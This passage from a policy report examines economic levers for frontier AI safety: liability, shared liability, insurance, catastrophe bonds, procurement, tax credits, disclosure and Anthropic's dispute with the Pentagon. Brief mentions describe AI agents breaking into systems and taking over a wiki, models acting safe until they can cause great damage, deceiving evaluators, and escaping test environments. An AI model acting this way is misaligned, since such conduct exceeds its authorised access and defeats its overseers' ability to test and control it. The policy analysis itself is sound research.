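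That is a reasonable answer for accidents a developer prevents, though a jury would find elasticities even harder to estimate than probabilities. It doesn't address accidents a developer hides. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are probably the closest real cases to Weil's near misses. OpenAI took weeks to confirm the takeover of the German wiki, and it would have had more reason to stay silent if an admission had exposed it to billions in punitive damages. The prospect of a large award might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue. It would also lead more victims to come forward, but only if they knew what had harmed them.

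If developers hide half of their near misses, the award has to double to keep the expected payment the same, which gives developers more reason to hide the next one. Weil's proposal therefore needs a way to force developers to disclose incidents, such as mandatory reporting with penalties for concealment.

### Making other developers cover the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remainder. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, in which surviving insurers contribute money to protect the policyholders of an insurer that fails.

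Take the developer worth $1 trillion again, and suppose four rivals are worth $1 trillion each. After a $5 trillion disaster, the victims could in principle collect everything instead of a fifth. The first developer's incentive doesn't change, because it loses $1 trillion either way and the $2 billion precaution still saves it only $0.5 billion. But the precaution now also saves each rival $0.5 billion. Together, the five companies save $2.5 billion, so they'd all be better off if they shared the cost of the precaution.

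The proposal depends on whether developers could reach such an agreement. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, negotiate common safety practices and audits, and share safety techniques, since each would lose money from the others' accidents. The statute could include an antitrust exemption to allow this. Such cooperation might work well for a cheap, visible precaution, but it seems less likely when caution means letting a rival get ahead. In Armstrong et al.'s race model, every team loses everything if any team causes a disaster, yet teams still cut safety to win. Sharing liability doesn't remove that temptation unless developers can also check on each other and punish those that cheat.

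Friedman would divide the remainder according to each developer's riskiness, so that safer companies owe smaller shares. The formula would use inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large, careful company would owe more than a small, reckless one, and couldn't reduce its share by spending another $2 billion on safety. To reward safety, the formula would need some measure of precautions, which developers would then have a reason to dispute.

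Moral hazard is also a risk, since a developer might take less care if its rivals will help to pay. The simplest protection is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first, as the guaranty funds do. Friedman hesitates to require this, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or put the developer's staff and technology in worse hands. The threshold could be lower if the company had to repay the others over time. Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists under another name, and that the public bears its cost. Shifting that cost to rival developers at least puts it on companies that can watch for carelessness.

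Even a whole industry has limited money. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than three times the combined value of the five companies in the example. Weil thought a related idea, joint liability among the parties responsible for an accident, would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. Insurers and investors in catastrophe bonds could add a limited amount to the pool.

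Shared liability also applies only after a court has found the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If claimants rarely win such rulings, other developers are unlikely to have to pay for the first one's mistakes.

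## Would insurers make developers safer?

Friedman's plan relies on rival developers to watch one another, because each might have to pay for the others' disasters. An insurer also pays for somebody else's accidents, but it can choose its customers, charge them in advance and tell them which precautions to take. But an insured developer loses less in an accident, so it has less reason to prevent one.

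### How an insurer reduces risk

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money whenever it prevents a claim. Trout describes several ways of doing this:

- Pricing: the insurer charges safer customers less. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of companies that jointly insures nuclear plants, can add a surcharge depending on what its engineers find at a reactor.
- Conditions: it covers only customers who take certain precautions. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone as well as a password.
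- Inspection: it checks what customers actually do. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.
- Research: it looks for better precautions. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles.
- Refusal: it turns a dangerous customer away, which can close a business that can't operate without insurance.

Suppose a developer faces $200 million in expected claims over a year, and a $50 million safety measure would cut them to $120 million. The table compares the developer's decision with and without insurance. It assumes that the insurer covers every claim and charges exactly what it expects to pay.

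| Developer's situation | Saving it expects | Saving minus cost | Buys the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, estimates the risk correctly | $80m | +$30m | Yes |
| Uninsured, thinks the measure prevents only $30m of claims | $30m | −$20m | No |
| Insured, and the insurer can check the measure | $80m | +$30m | Yes |
| Insured, and the insurer can't check it | 0 | −$50m | No |

The $40 million precaution described earlier lowers the developer's premium by $80 million, but only if the insurer can verify it. A developer that already estimates its risk correctly gains no extra incentive to take precautions from being insured, and may lose the incentive it had. But insurance can help when a developer underestimates its risk, because a better-informed insurer will charge a premium that reflects the actual risk.

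Both effects occur in practice. Cohen and Dehejia's study of road deaths also found strong evidence that drivers take less care when they have insurance. In a more encouraging case, an American state closed a public fund that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks. Owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20% (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*).

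### Trout's case for insurance

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something has already distorted the policyholder's incentives, and only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He expects this to happen mostly with catastrophes that injure third parties, where market forces do the least to prevent harm.

He finds several such distortions among frontier developers. They are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. One company's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power in 1979. Finally, the company that builds the most powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

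Trout puts the judgment-proof problem lower on his list. He takes $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and concludes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, though several start-ups probably couldn't.

His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than the theory. It includes reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on controlling future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. None of this shows how much more a developer should spend on safety.

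Accurate premiums alone wouldn't slow the race, as Trout acknowledges. In the earlier example of two developers, one that tested while the other didn't would be $8 billion worse off, even if its insurer passed on the whole saving in accident losses through a lower premium. But an insurer that covered both developers would have no stake in which one won, and it could require both to test so that neither lost ground to the other.

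A single insurer would also have more reason to pay for research. Suppose a $100 million project would cut the expected claims against each of five developers by $30 million. An insurer covering all five would save $150 million, more than the project's cost, but one covering only two would save $60 million and have no financial reason to fund it. Trout therefore wants one specialised insurer for the whole frontier industry, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

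Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. Wider demand for AI insurance would clearly bring his employer business, but it isn't obvious that a mutual owned by the developers would.

### What cyber insurers learned

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market for cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, grew but did little to improve security. The US Department of Homeland Security had similar hopes for cyber insurance in 2012, when it asked a group of experts how to expand the market. It expected insurers to discover which defences worked and reward companies for using them.

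Most cyber insurers base their premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. They ask about security in long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. A better safeguard therefore doesn't lower the premium, as in the last row of the table. Insurers could pay experts to test each customer's systems, but many avoid intrusive checks for fear of losing business to less demanding competitors.

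Insurers also don't always learn from the claims they pay. The lawyers they provide after a cyberattack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). When ransomware claims unexpectedly surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

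Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder. Companies don't have to report most incidents, and systems change so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to collect good data.

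Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on several basic defences. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* similarly credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, despite the enormous NotPetya attack, insurers' losses came to only 32% of premiums. But this doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that crude pricing fails to make customers safer, since they never denied that it could keep insurers solvent.

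Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium affects how much a company does. If the premium rises with revenue, a developer has some reason to release a risky model less widely, but a careful developer with the same revenue pays just as much.

### What would decide between them

The two sides are partly describing different customers. Most of the evidence from cyber insurance concerns ordinary businesses, which resemble deployers of AI more than developers like OpenAI. An insurer could afford to place engineers inside five frontier developers, but not to send them to thousands of small customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive disproportionate attention.

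Even a diligent insurer needs to know which safeguards work. Anthropic has said that its own tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and an outside insurer is unlikely to do better at first. The insurer could still require basic safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model, without knowing exactly how much risk they remove. Trout adds that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

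Insurers also need to know about accidents. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that governments should require more disclosure, and that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to defend a careless customer than to make that customer careful. He thinks strict liability would help, because hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful when the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

If one insurer covers the whole industry, strict liability would also give it more reason than negligence would to raise the usual standard of safety. Under negligence, courts often compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals. An insurer that helped one developer adopt a better safeguard could therefore make its other customers look careless and increase the claims it has to pay. It would still have a reason to bring the worst developer up to the usual standard.

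### Nuclear power

The closest precedent for Trout's proposal is American nuclear power. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s without insurance, and insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

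In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry. The operator of a large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments together provide about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has to decide whether to compensate victims further.

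That limit could be far too low. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than $100 billion, excluding the dismantling of the plant. Operators pay nothing towards losses above the limit, so it has the same effect as a judgment-proof company's limited assets.

The private layer gives insurers a reason to inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, whose plant ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's. Insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study published in 1975 estimated one in 20,000. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. This is good evidence that insurers can price a risk without a long record of losses, though reactor designs change much more slowly than AI models.

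The second layer does less to promote safety. Operators pay the same amount per reactor however careful they are, and only after an accident. This resembles Friedman's plan for AI developers, and it didn't lead operators to police one another. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body described earlier, only after the Three Mile Island accident. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums.

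Three Mile Island happened even though its operator had private liability insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. It's hard to say how large a part, since the federal regulator was also inspecting plants and could close them. Most nuclear operators were also local monopolies, so they had less to lose by sharing what they knew than AI developers, who compete for customers.

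### Texas oil wells

Texas offers more precise evidence. In the early 2000s the state began requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a guarantee that money would be available if the producer abandoned its wells without cleaning them up. The bond ranged from $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Producers usually buy these bonds from a specialised company, which charges a fee, pays the state if the producer doesn't clean up, and tries to recover the money from the producer. The company therefore has good reason to charge risky producers more or turn them away.

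In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower used state records to study the change. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the requirement immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of the market. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that remained, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs. Environmental results, including groundwater pollution, improved sharply. Most of the lost production went to larger companies with better records.

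Like Akey and Appel's study of industrial pollution, this is strong evidence that companies behave differently when they can no longer leave others to pay for the damage they cause. It also shows a drawback of such a rule, since some small producers closed. But a bond creates less moral hazard than insurance, because the producer still owes the money afterwards. The cost of plugging a well is also fairly predictable, so Texas could choose a sensible bond amount, whereas nobody can do that with much confidence for a frontier model.

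### The market for AI insurance

Most businesses have liability policies that don't mention AI and so cover many AI losses by default. Insurers are now trying to limit this coverage. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

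More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so in every policy. Still, CSIS worries that many businesses would give up uses of AI they couldn't insure.

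The reasons for withdrawing are familiar from cyber insurance. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well those customers control them, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. The number of US lawsuits involving generative AI also grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures quoted by CSIS. Testudo sells AI insurance, so it benefits when businesses worry about such lawsuits.

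A few insurers are choosing to cover AI. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they manage their AI systems before it will cover them. These checks could improve safety, but the largest policies of this kind pay only $25 million to $50 million. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to grow as cyber insurance did, to $16.6 billion in the United States. That would ease the shortage of cover, though by Schwarcz and Wolff's account, cyber insurers taught their customers little about security as their market grew.

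Frontier developers need far more cover than this. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 3% of the $10 billion harm in the report's first example. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company warned investors before its planned sale of shares that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

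Large companies such as Google and Microsoft also use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive spreads costs over time, but the parent still bears the loss. A developer that can afford to pay therefore has just as much incentive to be safe without outside insurance. With a captive, it would make the same choices as an uninsured developer. If it underestimated the risk, it would choose wrongly, with no outside insurer to correct it. Exclusions similarly leave deployers to pay for their AI systems' mistakes, which gives them more reason to choose a safe system or to use none.

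### Making insurance compulsory

If a government required developers to buy insurance, the requirement would do little unless developers could also be held liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier models. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the patient in the hospital example can't win a case against the developer, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand better safeguards.

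Whether insurance makes developers safer also depends on what the law requires them to buy. Trout expects little from requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, because he thinks insurers would compete on price, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover, and only for specified catastrophes. The policies would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which insurers usually exclude, and developers couldn't use their own captive insurers.

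This would be expensive. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. If an insurer did offer $2 billion of cover at 10%, a developer would pay $200 million a year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit.

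Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, as nuclear insurers do. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. Federal law also exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law, which might let a mutual impose safety rules that developers couldn't agree among themselves without antitrust risk. But a court might not extend that exemption to a rule that stopped members from releasing models, because it would restrict competition well beyond insurance.

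The larger problem is that $2 billion of coverage is small compared with the worst disasters. The model from the previous section has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion would halve that chance. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion expects to pay $2 million, so the precaution saves it only $1 million. It has no financial reason to offer a discount larger than that or to insist on the precaution. The policy limit protects the insurer from the rest of the loss, just as bankruptcy protects the developer.

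Compulsory insurance could still make such a disaster less likely if the precautions that prevent $2 billion accidents also help prevent larger ones. Trout thinks they will, to the extent that the two risks are related. That seems reasonable for security against theft, but less so for precautions against a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for losses that private insurers can't absorb. This would help victims, but taxpayers would carry part of the risk. The backstop would also create moral hazard unless the government charged careless developers more. Trout sees little reason to expect such pricing, since the federal terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates and there is evidence that insurers take less care as a result.

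More liability also makes insurance more expensive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make insuring against injury much more expensive and so harm the people it is meant to protect. This objection is stronger when the victims are customers, who would pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, than when they are bystanders.

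### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers won't. Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a way to do this based on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return for taking the risk. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

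Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, investors would want an extra return of four to six times that loss. The developer would pay for both the expected loss and the extra return, or 10% to 14% of the cover a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

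The bond contract has to define what counts as a disaster. Investors could pay when a court finds the developer liable, but victims might wait years for the money. They could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, but a catastrophe might not fit the definition. Investors could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because a rival was careless.

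Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. An AI disaster probably would coincide with one, because it would cause AI companies' shares to fall. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. They also argue that if AI catastrophe bonds didn't sell, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand what would trigger a payout.

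Reti and Weil would tie each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer developers paid less. The reward would be modest at first. Suppose five developers each had $100 million of cover, and the safest paid 10% of that a year while the riskiest paid 14%. The riskiest could save at most $4 million a year by becoming as safe as the best, so the $50 million measure in the earlier example would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. With $1 billion of cover each, the difference would be $40 million a year and the measure would pay for itself in 15 months, provided the index captured the improvement.

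## Can buyers, investors and governments reward safer developers?

Insurers and bond investors can reward a safer developer by charging it less, and customers can do so by paying it more, without waiting for an accident or a court ruling. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy works out how much safety customers would pay for when one provider sells several competing businesses access to a language model. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use chatbots to answer travellers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

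### One provider and several buyers

The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves them in reverse order. In the basic version, the provider never pays for accidents, so it earns money from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer of them.

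An agency's cost of serving one customer is

cost = a + b / N<sup>β</sup>

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive the avoidable accidents are, N is the amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly adding data reduces accidents. If b is $4 and β is 0.5, avoidable accidents cost 40 cents per customer with 100 training examples, 20 cents with 400 and 10 cents with 1,600. The first 300 extra examples save 20 cents per customer, and the next 1,200 save only 10.

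N combines the provider's work with the agency's own:

N = k + n<sup>ρ</sup>

The agency supplies k examples and the provider supplies n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples fit a travel agency's business less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's, but they help every agency.

Each agency adds examples until another one would cost more than it saves. It therefore has a target for N and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. If the target is 400 and the provider's work is worth 100 examples, the agency adds 300.

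### Too much safety or too little?

An agency with lower accident costs can charge less and take customers from its rivals. Because the rivals lose those customers, the agencies as a group gain much less than the agency that cut its costs. By Tsoy's formulas, a cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry when five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). If β is also 0.5, each agency aims for about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

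That may not be too much, because customers benefit from lower prices. When Tsoy counts this benefit, the same five agencies aim for slightly less than the best amount. The calculation still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can also make the agencies less careful. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 22%, because each spreads the cost of training over fewer customers.

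The provider's problem is that it can't collect the full value of its work. Suppose five agencies pay $40 for each example they make, the provider pays $1, and ρ is 0.5. The best amount for the group is 10,000 examples, which cost the provider $10,000 and save each agency $4,000, or $20,000 in total. But if bargaining gives the provider only half of the savings, it just breaks even at that amount. It makes the most profit by supplying a quarter as many, 2,500 examples, which cost it $2,500 and bring in $5,000.

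With a target of 400, the agencies in this example would make up the difference themselves, so their chatbots would be just as safe but cost more. When agencies rely entirely on the provider's training, as many small businesses must, the provider's shortfall can make their chatbots less safe. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but each bargains alone. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when agencies pay a fixed subscription than when they pay for each unit of text, since a per-unit charge discourages use.

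Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic remarks and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. The business that uses the AI bears the cost of these errors and knows how safe the AI is. Neither is true when a stolen AI model helps somebody attack a power grid.

### What buyers can observe

Buyers pay for safety only if it protects them and they can observe it. In 1998, Los Angeles made hygiene easier for customers to observe when it began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants became cleaner. They also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, though later researchers disputed that result.

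A bank choosing an AI model can check how often it gives wrong answers about mortgages. It can't easily check how well the developer guards the model against theft, and a thief would probably harm somebody else anyway. Better information would help with the bank's first difficulty but not the second, so somebody else has to provide the reward for protecting outsiders. The main ways of doing so differ in who pays and what has to be measured:

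| Instrument | Who pays | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The developer, which may pass the cost on to customers | Whether the developer meets a published standard |
| Government purchasing standard | Taxpayers, through the contract price | Whether the product meets the contract's conditions |
| Prize | A government or donor, after success | Whether an entry solves the stated problem |
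| Advance purchase commitment | The buyer, once the product exists | Whether the product meets the specification |
| Tax credit or subsidy | Taxpayers | How much the developer spent on qualifying work |
| Investor disclosure | The company, and shareholders if its value falls | Risks that could affect the company's value |

### Certification

A certifier can test things that customers can't, such as a developer's security, and report results that customers can compare. AI companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. But the standard covers how a company manages its AI systems, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model. A certificate for a model also becomes less informative each time the developer updates that model.

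Developers usually choose and pay the certifier, which then has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. A certification scheme for AI could copy all three changes, with developers paying into the fund.

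Customers will still pay little for a certificate that mainly protects people other than them. Ball's plan to shield certified developers from some lawsuits would give developers another reason to seek certification.

### Government purchasing

A government buys on behalf of the public, so it can pay for safety that private customers wouldn't. It could, for example, buy only from developers that report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that purchasing incentives and tax credits are politically easier than mandates because they don't impose compliance costs or slow development. This slightly understates the burden of purchasing standards, since testing a model for a government contract costs money and may delay its release. But a developer that finds the conditions too expensive can decline the contract.

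That freedom also limits how much a government can ask for. A developer that expects to make $100 million from a contract won't spend $150 million to qualify for it, unless the same precautions also help it win other customers. A purchasing standard has the most influence when many buyers adopt it. If ten governments each offered that contract with the same conditions, the developer would expect to make $1 billion and would spend the $150 million.

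Governments may also use their purchasing power for purposes other than rewarding safety. In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. This condition penalised a developer for keeping restrictions it considered necessary for safety.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

Prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid $4 million in 2025 to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers could check whether each repair worked. Judging a method for making models honest would be much harder, because a deceptive model might behave honestly throughout the contest.

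Researchers who do not win a prize get nothing, so the prize has to be larger than the cost of the research. If a $3 million project has a 20% chance of winning, the prize must exceed $15 million to make the project worthwhile. Small research groups may be unable to take that risk even if the prize is large enough. A prize also does not ensure that developers use the winning method.

An advance purchase commitment deals with this last problem by paying for use. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided that manufacturers met a specification and countries wanted the vaccine. A government could promise to buy monitoring software that detects a set proportion of AI agents trying to leave their test environment. This would probably help outside suppliers more than frontier developers, which already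 have plenty of customers. The buyer also has to write the specification in advance, and AI may have changed by the time a product meets it.

### Tax credits and subsidies

Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, along with deductions that favour testing and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) over work that only makes models more capable. If the government pays a fraction c of a precaution's cost, the precaution test becomes

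B × (1 − c) < s × Δp × H

A $40 million precaution that prevents $60 million of expected harm saves a developer only $30 million if the developer bears half the harm. The developer therefore needs a credit of more than 25% of the precaution's cost to take it. In general, the best credit equals the share of the harm that the developer doesn't bear, which is 50% here. The developer would then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. With a 75% credit, it would take a precaution costing up to $120 million to prevent the same $60 million of harm.

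A tax credit covers only what a developer spends. If $35 million of the $40 million is revenue lost by releasing later, even a 100% credit on the other $5 million leaves the developer with a $35 million cost, so it still declines. This is a serious weakness when developers are racing.

Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so developers could relabel much of their ordinary work as safety research. Some of the tax credit would pay for precautions they were going to take anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that extra work similar to what AI companies already do changes little, because commercial incentives determine how much safety they pay for. Tsoy's agencies respond in this way, cutting their own training in response to the provider's. A credit limited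 to research that developers wouldn't otherwise do would avoid some of this waste, but officials would have to know what each developer had planned.

Baker proposes a way to estimate the subsidy needed for catastrophic risks. He imagines a company worth $800 billion that would collapse once it owed $400 billion. The company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company counts only $40 million of it, or 8%.

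Baker then assumes that precautions have diminishing returns, with roughly every $20 million of spending cutting the risk tenfold. The results are closer together than the 8% suggests:

| | Spending on precautions | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Company considers only its own losses | $13.3m | $109m |
| Company considers everyone's losses | $35.2m | $8.7m |

The company already pays for more than a third of the best amount of precautions because the first ones are so effective. But spending the remaining $22 million would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Baker wants a policy that makes the company act on society's risk instead of its own. In his example, a 92% tax credit would do this and cost the government about $32 million, including $12 million for precautions the company would have taken anyway.

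These figures depend heavily on how effective the spending is. Baker also considers that spending prompted by regulation might achieve only half as much per dollar. If that applied to everything beyond the first $13.3 million, the best total spending would rise to about $45 million, and about $17 million of expected harm would remain. Nobody knows the real chance of such a disaster or how quickly spending reduces it, so a government couldn't set the credit this precisely.

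The economist Charles Jones reaches a much larger figure for the United States as a whole. He estimates that it should spend 1% to 8% of its national income on AI safety each year, according to a summary in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). The lower figure is about $290 billion. These figures are large because governments place a high value on lives. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This reasoning supports spending a lot of public money if it reduces the risk, but it doesn't settle whether developers, universities or government laboratories should receive the money.

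Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues for public spending on political grounds. He says politicians have little to gain and much to lose from safety policy as long as voters give AI little attention.

### What investors learn

American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

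This doesn't tell investors whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. Regulators could require every developer to report the same things, such as serious incidents, test results and safety spending. Incident reports would probably be the most useful, because a company can inflate its reported safety spending by relabelling other work.

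Even investors who understood the risk would bear only part of the worst losses. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). In a disaster that caused $5 trillion in damage, its shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, or 30% of the total. At the earlier valuation of $800 billion, they could have lost at most 16%, so a rising share price gives owners somewhat more reason for caution.

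Pension funds and index funds have a stronger reason, since they own shares in thousands of companies that such a disaster could damage. But they may have little influence. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. An outside shareholder who wants more caution can complain or sell, and selling has little effect if other investors will buy.

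### What the Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is an unusual chance to see what happens when a developer refuses a customer's terms. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its own terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

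On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. The company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) confirms that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic because of the refusal.

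Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) puts the lost contract at $200 million. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $14 billion a year, so the whole contract equaled only about 1.4% of a year's sales. The supply-chain label put much more revenue at risk because it could also drive away other agencies and military contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the ban could cost the company billions in revenue.

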